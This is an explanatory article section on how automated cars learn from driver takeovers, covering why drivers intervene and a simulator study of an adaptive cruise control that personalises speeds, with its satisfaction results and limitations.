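### Whose intent a takeover expresses

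With an ordinary driver, the log shows when the takeover happened and what the person did next, but seldom why. A driver who takes the wheel near the parked van could have any of these reasons:

| Motive | What the driver thinks | What the car should learn |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | The gap is too short | Wait for a longer gap |
| Navigation | I want to turn off before the van | Nothing about passing |
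| Comfort | The car is steering out too sharply | Pass at the same time, but more smoothly |
| Impatience | We could have gone by now | Accept a shorter gap |
| Distrust | I doubt it has seen the van | Possibly nothing |

Takeovers for safety and takeovers out of impatience call for opposite changes to how the car drives. If a fleet's logs contain both equally often and the training treats them alike, they may cancel out and leave the car's driving unchanged. The categories that Ren and colleagues report don't separate the two, because they describe the driving task and not the driver's motive. A takeover during a lane change, for example, could belong in any row of the table.

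Their test results suggest that many takeovers may not have been about safety. Every test scene comes from a log in which somebody took control, yet the deployed model passed the checks in 71% of the scenes when it drove the reconstructions by itself. Either most of these drivers took over for some reason other than avoiding a crash, or they reasonably feared a crash that would not have happened. The simulated drives may also differ from the original ones, so the 71% is only a rough guide.

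Asking drivers why they intervened gives better evidence. In a 2024 on-road study, summarised in *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, participants used a cruise control that adapts its speed to bends and speed limits, and labelled the reasons for their own interventions. The most common reason was that they preferred a different speed, with no other traffic involved. Drivers who intervened for this reason more often were also less satisfied with the system. This agrees with the MIT study of hands-free driving.

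The same drivers intervened consistently in particular places, but not in similar places elsewhere. A driver might slow down for one bend on the way to work but not for similar ones. A general driving policy can hardly learn this, because the bends look alike to the network. It would slow down either for all of them or for none.

People also differ in how quickly they act. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on takeovers requested by the car and describes large variation in how long drivers need. Voluntary takeovers differ because the driver chooses the moment. But if reaction times vary as much there, a fixed one-second warning period suits only some drivers, which is a reason to offer several shifts and choose among them.

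A takeover reflects the motive of the person in the driver's seat. A cyclist beside the car or an oncoming driver cannot take over. In the fleet study, some of the drivers were safety testers, who presumably follow company instructions, and the training mixes their takeovers with everyone else's. All customers get the same resulting system, including those who liked the old one.

### A cruise control that adapts to its driver

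A carmaker could instead let each car learn from its own driver. The February 2026 study on driver satisfaction tested this with the same kind of cruise control, which regulates speed but does not steer. Most of the study's researchers work at Porsche. They recruited 43 regular users of driver assistance internally and had them drive a winding 4.5 km rural road in a moving simulator.

The system stores a speed for every point on the route and updates it after each drive. To allow for late reactions, it extends each pedal intervention backwards by half its length, up to the distance driven in three seconds. People also tend to overcorrect, so it then averages the driver's speed with its own and smooths the result. For example, if the driver accelerates from 80 to 100 km/h over 100 metres, the new profile starts to rise 50 metres earlier, with a target of about 90 km/h. If the driver still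 isn't satisfied, they can move the speed further by intervening again on the next drive.

Each participant drove with the ordinary system, twice with interventions and once without, and then did the same with the adaptive one. They rated both systems on scales from 1 to 5.

| Measure | Ordinary system | Adaptive system |
|---|---|---|
| General satisfaction | 3.69 | 4.27 |
| Satisfaction with the speeds | 3.06 | 4.14 |
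| Share of driving time with any intervention | 54.7% | 23.0% |
| Share with a pedal intervention | 22.3% | 12.0% |

Forty of the 43 participants preferred the adaptive system's speeds, and 34 were more satisfied with it overall. This is direct evidence of what people want, unlike success rates and collision counts. The researchers note that other work on personalised driving usually measures how well a system copies the driver, not whether the driver likes the result.

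Some of the effect may have other causes. The adaptive system always came second, because it needed the earlier interventions to learn from, and by then the participants knew the road. They also knew that the systems would adjust to their preferences in some way. Part of the fall in interventions comes from how the researchers counted them. If a driver had set the speed 5 km/h higher, the adaptive system kept that setting on the next drive, and it no longer counted as an intervention. This saves the driver some effort, but the system only has to remember the setting. The fall in pedal interventions is better evidence that the system learned intent, because it had to estimate what the driver wanted.

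To avoid the problem of mixed motives, the study used a route with no situations that the system could not handle, so the researchers could treat every intervention as a preference. The system still learned from accidental interventions, and participants found it irritating to undo the effects. It could also learn to drive above the speed limit, which the ordinary system never does. It would then be following the driver's wishes but breaking the law and perhaps harming people who live along the road.

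The most common complaint was that the adaptive system gave no explanation for its speed. It might show a limit of 70 km/h and drive at another speed because of something the driver had done on an earlier trip. Several participants preferred the ordinary system overall mainly for this reason, even though they liked the adaptive one's speeds better. On a real road, a driver who doesn't understand why the car is speeding up may well brake, and the system would record that as a preference for driving slower. For real cars, the researchers propose that a program first classify the reason for each intervention, and that the system change its speed only where the same driver intervenes consistently over several drives.
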